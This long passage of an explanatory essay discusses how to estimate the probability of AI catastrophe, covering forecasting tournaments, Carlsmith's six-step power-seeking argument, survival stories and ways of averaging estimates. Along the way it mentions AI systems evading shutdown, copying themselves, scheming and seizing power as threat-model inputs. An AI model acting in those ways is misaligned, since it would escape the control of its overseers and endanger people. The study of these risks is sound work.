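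The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived, which is close to the comparison behind the official's own 15%. The worried participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. In a discussion of the report, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, because the past can't provide the evidence. Another thought this was probably true, but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument probably isn't good enough if it can't persuade smart people with good track records to raise their estimate from 0.1% even to 1 or 2%. Both are right, but the reply is stronger against an estimate of 20% than against one of 2%.

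The official can draw only limited conclusions from the failure to converge. The organizers chose people because they disagreed strongly, and such people may be especially hard to persuade. Nearly all the skeptics were superforecasters and all the worried participants were experts from overlapping social circles, so she can't tell whether forecasting skill, professional knowledge or social ties explain the difference. The project does make it harder to blame slow comment threads, since these participants had eight weeks of calls and barely changed their estimates either.

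### What an answer is worth

The organizers also asked which events before 2030 would change people's minds. They compared these events by their value of information, a measure that depends on how far each possible outcome would move a person's estimate and how likely she thinks that outcome is.

Here is a simple version for the official, who is at 15%. In every row, her possible later estimates again average to 15%.

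| Question | Chance of yes | Estimate if yes | Estimate if no | Average change | Could it change her vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do testers find AI models that can evade shutdown? | 30% | 22% | 12% | 4.2 points | No |
| Does an AI disaster kill a million people? | 0.1% | 90% | 14.9% | 0.15 points | No |
| Do researchers find a reliable way to check an AI system's goals? | 20% | 7% | 17% | 3.2 points | Yes |

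The disaster would shock her, but she thinks it so unlikely that she expects to learn almost nothing by waiting to see whether it happens. The answer to the shutdown question would change her estimate the most on average, by about a sixth of the 25.5 points it would change if an oracle told her whether the catastrophe will happen. But it can't change her vote, since her estimate would be either 12% or 22%, both above the 9.5% threshold. If she has to decide what to wait for, she should choose the question about checking an AI system's goals, even though its answer would change her estimate less on average.

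One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between the two sides in the collaboration was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that models had dangerous abilities such as evading shutdown and copying themselves. The institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 points separating a typical pair of participants.

One reason such numbers are small is that the two groups agreed about much of the near future, and a question can be expected to bring them together only if they disagree about its answer. Each side's present estimate is the average of its possible later ones, so if both sides think a discovery equally likely, they should expect the gap afterward to be the same, on average, as it is now. Questions about progress in many AI abilities were not very informative for either side. A highly informative question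 was whether their own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers is reasonable if they are well informed, but it could also keep a whole group waiting for someone else to change their mind first.

In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each to name plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, and then events that would change it further if the earlier ones happened. The team turned these branching answers, called conditional trees, into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters rated how informative the questions were.

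The researchers then compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. One of the popular questions asked about "human-machine intelligence parity". Narayanan and Kapoor thought governments could learn very little from a Metaculus forecast on the same subject. The superforecasters more or less agreed, rating the popular question at 0.14% of the value of knowing the final answer.

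Even the best new question, whether AI will cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and the response will be ineffective, reached only 6.3%. A government that waited for a yes would get it only after many people had died. The runner-up, which reached 3.6% and resolves in 2030, is more useful. It concerns whether AI systems do something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

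McCaslin and colleagues warn that eight people is a small sample and that the forecasters made some of these forecasts very quickly. The ratings also record what people say would change their minds. The researchers can't check whether people change their minds as they said they would until the questions resolve.

### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

AI is a bad subject for testing long-range forecasts because all the long-range forecasts about it are still open. Most older forecasts on other subjects don't help either. Luke Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts that covered ten years or more, and reports in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* that the forecasters had often worded them too vaguely to check and had rarely said how confident they were.

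*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) found an exception in forecasts that Tetlock had collected himself. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and other well-informed people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The outcomes were known by 2022.

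Specialists on nuclear proliferation did much better than non-specialists. Their average Brier score was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-specialists (lower is better). When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. They also beat a rule that gave every country the average rate of change, even though the rule used the true rate, which nobody could have known beforehand. Their forecasts for different periods were also more consistent with each other, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who checks her dates against each other as the official did.

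Specialists on borders had no such advantage, scoring 0.097, slightly worse than the non-specialists' 0.092. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors on borders also grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors on proliferation. So expertise can improve a 25-year forecast on some subjects but not others, and nobody seems to have known in advance which ones. The safer guess is that forecasting extinction from AI is more like forecasting borders, because specialists in proliferation could study several countries that had built a bomb, tried to or given up, and AI researchers have no such cases.

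The two years' samples totalled only 47 forecasters, and Tetlock and colleagues had picked slow-moving subjects to give them a chance of being accurate. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could only give probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

Another of the 1997 questions comes closer to AI. It asked for the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
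|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack came by 2022, so the specialists, who had given lower probabilities, got better scores. Those scores don't help the official judge the risk up to 2097, though, because the better and worse forecasters gave nearly the same estimates of it. On AI, the tournament's groups gave very different answers about 2100 but were equally accurate on the questions that had resolved, so she can't use their accuracy to choose between them.

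Tetlock and colleagues also calculated what the scores would have been if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. The specialists would have averaged 0.85 and the others 0.73, so the group with the better record would have had the worse one. An AI catastrophe would reverse forecasters' records in the same way. As long as none happens, whoever gave it the lowest probability will have the best record on that question, whether the danger was imaginary or people were lucky.

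### What the experts expect in 2026

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts at regular intervals over three years. The panel shows whether the forecasters learned anything from the surprises.

The superforecasters seem to have moved toward the experts' view. The panel rates AI's expected effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters now expect AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work slightly sooner than the experts do, with medians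 of 2047 and 2050 respectively, assuming it arrives before 2100.

The panel's forecasts may still underestimate how fast AI is improving. In the same wave, the panel forecast the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that AI models would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

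(Panel results need careful reading. The dates above are for when a majority of the panel will *agree* that such AI exists. As comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record, it had to correct its description of an earlier result because the question was about what panelists would conclude, and not simply about what would happen.)

In the next wave, in May and June 2026, the panel answered a question about catastrophes, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, with AI as the direct cause. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030.

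| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures suggest how much the forecasters' mistakes about AI progress should matter. By 2100, the risk is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Suppose a superforecaster assumed slow progress in 2022 and gave AI extinction a 0.38% chance, but now expects rapid progress. If the same factor applied to extinction, she should raise her estimate to about 1.9%, which is still below the 3% that the AI experts gave in 2022.

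The official can compare her own weights with the table more easily than with the earlier surveys. Her threshold for a recoverable AI disaster is also a tenth of humanity within five years, and her date of October 2051 is close to 2050. She gave such disasters 5%, the median expert's figure for the rapid world, but the expert's 5% includes extinction, which she weights separately. Unless most of her 15% is for futures in which people lose control and survive, she is far more pessimistic than the typical expert on the panel is even about the rapid world.

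### What 2030 could settle

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Other questions cover employment in rich countries, the share of the US economy that comes from software, and the use of nuclear weapons. Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions also resolve in 2030.

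By then it should be clearer which group forecasts AI better over eight years, and whether the best forecasters are more or less worried about 2100 than everyone else. If they turn out to be mostly worried, or mostly not, that would be the first real evidence from track records about whom to believe. The institute leaves open how much anyone should then trust them about the rest of the century. The proliferation specialists' record suggests some caution, because they forecast well over 25 years but had no distinct view of the next 75.

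Tetlock and colleagues worry that skeptics about forecasting will dismiss a success as luck and that its defenders will blame a failure on a badly designed test. They propose that both sides commit in advance to how far each result would change their estimates. The official and her colleague could do this now with the question about AI models that evade shutdown. She has already said that she would move to 22% if testers find such models by 2030 and to 12% if they don't. Suppose he says that the discovery would raise his estimate tenfold, as it would for the skeptics in the collaboration, taking him from 0.015% to 0.15%. Even if both keep their commitments, she will still vote for the licensing law and he will still vote against it.

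## Whether breaking a catastrophe into steps gives a better estimate

The official and her colleague differ by a factor of 1,000 on the chance of an AI catastrophe, and they have no track record to show who is closer. They might at least find out where they disagree by using decomposition, in which each of them lists the steps that have to happen before a catastrophe, estimates how likely each one is, and multiplies the estimates.

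The rule behind it is exact. The chance that A, B and C all happen is:

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. With two steps, the estimate is the chance that advanced AI arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. A longer chain works the same way. People accept this rule but disagree about whether anyone can supply good numbers for it and whether a list of steps covers every way a catastrophe could happen.

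### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known list of steps comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimates the chance that APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans.

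| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
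| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He gives reasons for each number. The 20% chance that incentives are weak, for example, comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialized systems could do the same work without making plans or understanding power. He puts the chance that a trillion dollars of damage leads to permanent disempowerment at only 40%, because that is about six Hurricane Katrinas, and people might well respond effectively at that point.

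Carlsmith calls his 5% estimate unstable. When he used low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever was on his mind. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%. Expecting powerful AI sooner can't explain all of that increase, because even certainty that people could build APS systems by 2070 would raise the product only to 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later step or about catastrophes that don't fit the list.

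Open Philanthropy asked people to review a draft and give their own probabilities. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports Ben Garfinkel's estimate as 0.4%, although he still thinks major efforts to reduce the risk are justified. Soares used fewer steps, with probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. The reviewers' highest estimate was therefore at least 190 times their lowest, even though they had all read the same argument.

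Twenty-one superforecasters also reviewed the report, and their median for the whole chain was 1%. They disagreed with Carlsmith less about whether powerful systems would arrive than about the later steps. Their medians for the last three steps were 25%, 5% and 40%, against his 65%, 40% and 95%.

Those three medians multiply to 0.5%, so no single person could consistently hold them and also put the whole chain at 1%. Each superforecaster could still have been consistent, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person, and the product of the medians need not equal the median of the products. Multiplying a group's median answers can therefore give a total that nobody in the group believes.

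### The multiple-stage fallacy

Small changes to the probability of every step can greatly change the overall probability. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, but at 70% they give 12%, and at 90% they give 53%. The licensing law's break-even probability is about 9.5%, so the official should vote for the law if she gives each step 70% and against it if she gives each 65%, which makes the overall probability 7.5%. Few people can tell whether their confidence in a claim about AI in 2050 is 65% or 70%.

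Random errors of this kind would partly cancel out over six steps. But Yudkowsky thinks the errors mostly go in one direction, so that people who multiply many steps get answers that are too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his argument with a forecast by Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

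The most important error is treating the steps as if they were independent. By March, it was clear that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so his chances at later stages should have risen. Silver knew that the probability of each step should assume the earlier steps had already happened, but people find it hard to change their minds enough about a success they are only imagining.

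The official can see how much this matters by supposing that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 50% chance if it is easy. Her average for any single step is 70%, and multiplying six of those gives 12%. The right answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.5⁶, which is 27%. Once five steps have happened, she should be nearly sure that AI is hard to control, so she should give the sixth step 88% instead of 70%.

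Leaving out routes to the outcome is another source of error. Trump collected enough delegates during the fifth stage that he never needed to win the convention fight Silver had listed as the sixth. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound for this reason. For instance, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives are weak, or a system without all three properties might seize power. He says he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases. His total also leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

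People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 1. Suppose a process has ten steps and each is really 98% likely, so the whole process is 82% likely. Someone who thinks it arrogant to go above 90% will give each step 90% at most, and get a total of no more than 35%. A skeptic can make such a person's total as low as he likes by adding steps. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method, and calls it "a doomed methodology".

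That goes too far. Carlsmith discusses all three problems and replies that guessing the conclusion directly can hide how many conditions it depends on. In the comments on his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he adds that he doesn't see giving up decomposition as a solution. Someone who says "15%" without listing steps may still have failed to consider some routes, and may be just as wary of extreme numbers, but nobody can find those mistakes. Yudkowsky could criticize Silver in such detail because Silver had published his stages.

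Listing many *alternative* routes to an outcome can have the opposite effect and make it look too likely, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Suppose a worried analyst thinks of 20 independent ways AI could cause a catastrophe. If each really has a 0.3% chance, the chance of at least one is about 6%. But if he has the "humility bias" that titotal describes and won't go below 3% for any of them, he will get 46%. So a reluctance to give extreme probabilities lowers the total when every item has to happen and raises it when any one of them is enough.

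### Four ways to survive

Carlsmith's steps lead toward catastrophe, so doubting any of them lowers the estimate. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They argue that AI will destroy humanity unless one of four things happens:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
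- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

The philosophers compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, stopping at the first heads. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. To get the chance of destruction, we multiply the chance that technical plateau fails by the chance that cultural plateau fails once technical plateau has failed, and so on for the other two ways of surviving. If each way has a 20% chance once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%.

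Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary people's numbers.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Fan of alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Fan of a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

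(They also describe someone who gives each story between 5% and 25%, and put the resulting chance of destruction between roughly 24% and 81%. By their own formula the lower figure should be 32%.)

Cappelen and colleagues don't claim to know which row is right, but they think the strong optimist is unreasonable and the chance of destruction is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance can keep the chance of destruction below 5% only by being more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work if extremely powerful AI arrives. They think this is a lot of confidence, given the problems with both. Companies and countries are competing to build stronger systems, powerful AI may pursue the same resources as people, and every form of oversight has some weak point, such as a tired human operator or a faulty shutdown switch.

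In her 2025 commentary *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Kate Vredenburgh describes the approach as reversing the usual debate, in which most writers assume humanity will survive and then look for reasons to doubt it. But the arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's. A 20% chance that a ban saves humanity is an 80% chance that one more step toward destruction happens. The two approaches differ in which side has to make its case. Suppose someone distrusts all specific claims about the future and gives each of them 20%. They would get a 0.006% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's six steps and a 41% chance from the four survival stories, more than 6,000 times as much.

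Carlsmith tried to guard against this by restating his argument in terms of survival. He gave a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070, a 20% chance that incentives to build them will be weak if they are feasible, and so on, and still got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He also cut the argument to three steps (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about a 5% chance of catastrophe. These checks are easier to pass than they look, because he already knew the answer he had to match, and he admits that he had grown used to thinking in six steps. A better test would randomly assign people to different versions of the argument.

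The framing can also hide how many things survival requires. Oversight is only one item on the list, but Cappelen and colleagues consider a period of a few thousand years, so it has to keep working all that time. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, it would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 years. They argue that even if AI helps to make AI safer, there will be periods when new abilities outrun the safeguards, and one such period may be enough. (The long period also means that their totals aren't comparable with the official's 15%, which covers 25 years.)

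The estimate depends heavily on whether survival requires one success or many. If any one of six safeguards is enough and each has an 80% chance of failing, the chance of catastrophe is 26%. If all six have to work and each has an 80% chance of working, it is 74%. Participants in a discussion described in *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* thought that Carlsmith's model leaned too far toward the optimistic picture, in which any one safeguard is enough, but that switching entirely to the pessimistic one would be no better.

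### A lower bound and an upper bound

The philosopher Leonard Dung suggests estimating the risk both from a list of steps toward catastrophe and from a list of survival stories. The first gives a lower bound because it will miss some catastrophes, and the second gives an upper bound because it will miss some ways of surviving. For example, the second list might miss the possibility that many powerful AI systems hold one another in check, although most of them don't share human goals and people can't control them. Cappelen and colleagues had counted this as a kind of oversight, but Dung replies that the label doesn't help if nobody considered the possibility when assigning oversight a probability. Adding a catch-all story for "anything else" doesn't help much either, since nobody can judge how likely it is without knowing what it contains.

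If someone's lower bound is higher than her upper bound, at least one of her estimates is wrong. Suppose the official uses the same outcome and date for both methods. If she gives each of the six steps toward catastrophe 90% and each of the four survival stories 20%, she gets a lower bound of 53% and an upper bound of 41%, so she would have to revise something. This check is useful, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the bounds are correct. If Carlsmith was too pessimistic about one of his steps, the true risk could be lower than his "lower bound".

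In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You might list illness, a better party and a canceled babysitter as reasons the friend might not come, and it would be odd if the friend stayed away for an entirely different reason. This comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because we have seen many friends miss parties but have never seen a civilization survive extremely powerful AI. Still, a survival story missing from their list would have to be quite likely to change the estimate much. If it had a 10% chance of saving humanity once the other four had failed, the estimate would fall only from 41% to 37%.

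The separate steps can help the official see what her licensing law might change, even if she trusts neither total. Suppose she accepts Carlsmith's numbers and thinks the law would cut the chance of a trillion dollars of damage from 65% to 40%, given that the earlier steps happen. If nothing else changed, the total would fall from 5.1% to 3.2%. Her colleague might reply that developers will evade the license or that the danger lies in another country, and evidence can bear on both objections.

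The survival stories suggest a less obvious objection to her law. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city, but a safety measure stops it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They conclude that people who put their hopes in a ban may have reason to prefer making companies pay for accidents afterward over licensing them in advance. (They say clearly that they don't support causing accidents, and that preventing a particular one may still be right.)

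Suppose the official gives each story a 20% chance, then decides that her law would raise the chance of oversight to 30% but lower the chance of a ban to 10%. The risk of destruction would be 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 40%, barely below the 41% she started with. She may instead think that the law would make a ban more likely, since licensing gives a government the staff and powers to enforce one. She would not have considered the law's effect on a ban if she had estimated only a single p(doom).

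### Ranges in place of single numbers

Carlsmith calculated his total from one number for each step, though he was unsure of all of them. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates's entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, used a range of values for each step. Bates combined values from these ranges into many synthetic forecasts, each with its own total. Multiplying several uncertain numbers produces many small totals and a few very large ones.

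Bates's headline figure for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%. He argues that means are misleading when the possible values differ by several orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. *Dissolving AI Risk* gives a 33.2% chance that the risk is below 1% and a 7.6% chance that it is above 35%.

The 1.6% is a geometric mean. To calculate one for *n* numbers, we multiply them together and take the *n*th root, which gives very small numbers a lot of influence. If the risk has four equally likely values of 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 40%, their geometric mean is about 1.9%, while their ordinary mean is about 11%. The official should vote against the licensing law if she uses the geometric mean and for it if she uses the ordinary one.

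For her vote, the ordinary mean is right. Imagine four urns in which 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 40% of the balls are red. If someone picks an urn at random and draws a ball from it, the chance of red is 11%, and anyone who bet as if it were 1.9% would lose money over many draws. It makes no difference that three of the four urns contain very few red balls. (Whether a geometric mean is a good way of pooling *different people's* forecasts is another matter.)

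Bates's own results show that 1.6% is too low to use in an expected value calculation. Worlds where the risk is above 35% have a combined probability of 7.6%, so they alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall probability. Bates grants that people could argue about whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds.

His calculation shows how the probability of catastrophe varies across possible worlds, which the mean leaves out. If most of that probability comes from a small share of worlds, research that could show whether we live in one of them would be especially valuable.

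His ranges also can't correct for a route to catastrophe that Carlsmith's list of steps leaves out, because every synthetic forecast leaves it out too. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* thought 5% was too low, because it implies about 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. Putting a range around the 5% won't change the mind of someone who thinks the world is generally headed for trouble.

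### Steps that someone can measure

Decomposition works better for smaller harms, where people can check some of the steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it to specific scenarios, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to cyberattacks. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year on small firms in one region. If 5% succeed and each success costs $200,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If a new AI model raised the success rate to 8%, the expected loss would rise to $16 million.

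Researchers can test part of this by giving the model hacking tasks from a benchmark. They can't directly measure how much a model that solves a certain task would help real criminals, so they ask experts, using the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a modified version of the Delphi method that Saeri and colleagues used. Each expert first studies the risk model alone and estimates every value in it. The group then discusses the largest disagreements, and the organizers combine the experts' revised estimates.

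For each value, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible figures, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. Earlier research suggests that letting people choose their own interval makes them less overconfident. The method takes a lot of work. One ransomware model has ten uncertain factors, and experts must estimate each at five levels of AI ability, so each expert has to supply 50 sets of figures with reasons.

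Much of an estimate built from steps is still opinion. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records doubts about whether expert judgment is reliable on such new and technical questions. Few people understand both AI development and the field where the harm would occur, and their time is expensive. Some participants wanted to see whether language models could replace these experts, but others worried that nobody has properly validated this. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes a way to evaluate such replacements and mentions an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

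Mistakes in a model of this kind can come to light, which is its advantage over Carlsmith's chain. If the experts expect 80 successful attacks next year and insurers record 300, the experts will know that at least one of their numbers was wrong, and records of attempts and losses may show which. Such models could help the official with the 5% she gave to a recoverable AI disaster, at least for the parts that resemble attacks people have already seen. They can help much less with her 15%. Researchers can test whether an AI system can break into a computer, but they have no benchmark for whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a permanent loss of human control, the step on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed most.

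## What goes wrong when a person's estimate ranges widely

Nobody can measure the later steps toward a catastrophe, so many people answer with a range instead of a single number. Lists of p(doom) figures often give "10–90%" for Jan Leike, who was head of alignment at OpenAI in 2023. The range came from Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him that year for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, and asked how likely "a very bad outcome from AI" was. Leike didn't think the question was very useful, because his answer would depend more on his "current mood" than on the world. Wiblin said his own guess was more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too."

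If Leike gave the official this range at a hearing on the licensing law, she would need to ask what he meant by it.

### What the range might mean

Wiblin was mainly declining to be more precise. He hadn't spent much time on the number, and he said that where it fell within the range would hardly affect his day-to-day decisions. That is a good reason to stop refining the estimate, since someone who would do the same work at 10% as at 90% gains little by choosing between them.

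Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, appears in the same lists with the same range, but he was describing which views he found unreasonable, not giving his own estimate. He wrote in 2022 that, assuming very powerful AI arrived soon, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

A range can also come from uncertainty about a fact that much of the risk depends on. One commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* constantly thinks about how the risk depends on whether AI systems scheme, meaning they pretend to share their makers' goals while pursuing others. Suppose the official puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% if they scheme and 10% if they don't, and thinks the two cases equally likely. Her probability is then 50%. She should still report the 10% and the 90%, so that readers can see that finding out whether AI systems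 scheme would move her estimate by 40 points.

Sometimes a speaker gives a wide range because they have several definite estimates of different things. Wiblin's "very bad outcome" could mean a takeover, extinction or something else, by any date. Christiano, whose list supports figures from 11% to 46%, could have answered "11 to 46%" without being unsure about any of them. The official should ask for each figure separately rather than average them, since the average wouldn't be the probability of anything.

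Leike himself attributed his wide range to mood. Carlsmith describes something similar in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Doom feels less likely to him than his abstract reasoning suggests, and he has come to give that gut feeling less weight. A person who hasn't decided how much to trust each might say 5% over dinner and 30% after an afternoon of reading.

The people around someone can have the same effect. titotal imagines a prominent thinker who casually puts the risk from a newly discovered danger at 5%. Others read this and give similar figures, until 5% seems like the moderate position. If the first person had said 0.1%, the group might have settled there instead. Someone with friends in two such groups may end up with two estimates, one for each group. It is reasonable to treat other people's opinions as evidence, but that evidence stays the same whichever group the person is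 with.

### Turning a range into one number

Suppose the official's range for an AI catastrophe is 1% to 50%. She needs a single probability to calculate expected value, and there are several ways to get one:

- The midpoint is (1% + 50%)/2 = 25.5%.
- If she spreads her belief evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 1–2% is as likely to contain the right figure as 10–20%, the mean is (50% − 1%)/ln(50) = 12.5%.
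- The geometric mean of the odds is 9.1%. The odds are 1 to 99 at one end and 1 to 1 at the other.
- The geometric mean of the probabilities is √(1% × 50%) = 7.1%.

The licensing law's break-even probability is about 9.5%, so the same opinion about AI would lead her to vote for the law if she used the midpoint or the logarithmic mean, and against it if she used either geometric mean.

The geometric means of the probabilities of an event and its opposite may not add up to 100%. If the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 50%, the chance of avoiding it is between 50% and 99%. The geometric means of the ends of these ranges are about 7% and 70%, which add up to only 77%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead solves this problem, because the resulting probabilities always add up to 100%.

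The bottom of the range can matter as much as the choice of formula.

| Range | Midpoint | Mean if even on a log scale | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 50% | 25.5% | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| 0.1% to 50% | 25.1% | 8.0% | 2.2% |
| 0.01% to 50% | 25.0% | 5.9% | 0.7% |

Lowering the bottom of a range from 1% to 0.01% barely changes the midpoint but cuts the geometric mean by a factor of ten. Few people have a good reason for choosing one of these lower bounds over the other. titotal compares guessing a probability with guessing the population of Tanzania. Someone who knows almost nothing about Tanzania can still be fairly sure that it has more than 10,000 people and fewer than several billion, but we have no similar common knowledge about how small the chance of extinction could be.

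No formula can recover information that the range leaves out. If the official's estimate is 50% when AI systems scheme and 1% when they don't, her range leaves out how likely they are to scheme. If that likelihood is 20%, her probability of catastrophe is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%. She should support the law if she thinks scheming is more than about 17% likely, and she can look for evidence about how likely it is.

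Leike's range causes less trouble here, though it is wider in percentage points. Its midpoint is 50%, its logarithmic mean is 36% and its geometric mean is 30%. If he meant the same outcome, date and assumptions as the official, he should support the law whichever of the three figures he uses.

### Pooling several people's estimates

The official faces a similar choice when she combines different people's estimates. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the worried group ended at a median of 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%. The arithmetic mean is 10.1%. To use the geometric mean of odds, she converts the estimates to odds of 0.25 and 0.0012, multiplies these, takes the square root and converts the result back to a probability, which gives 1.7%. If these estimates covered her 25 years rather than the period to 2100, she would vote for the law at 10.1% and against it at 1.7%.

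The arithmetic mean makes sense if she thinks one of the groups is right but has no idea which. If she trusts one group more, she should give its estimate more weight. She should support the law if she thinks the worried group has more than about a 47% chance of being right.

People who prefer the geometric mean of odds usually think of the forecasters as peers who have each seen part of the evidence, so that the best estimate lies between their estimates on a scale of evidence. On that scale, doubling the odds is the same step whether the probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 20% to 33%. Many forecasters use the geometric mean of odds by default.

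It also has a property called external Bayesianity, which the statistician Albert Madansky introduced in 1964. A pooling rule has this property if a group that shares new evidence gets the same answer whether its members update before or after they pool. For example, if everyone agrees that a new finding doubles the odds of catastrophe, the pooled odds double either way.

| Order | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
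|---|---|---|
| Before the finding | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Pool, then update | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Update, then pool | 16.8% | 3.4% |

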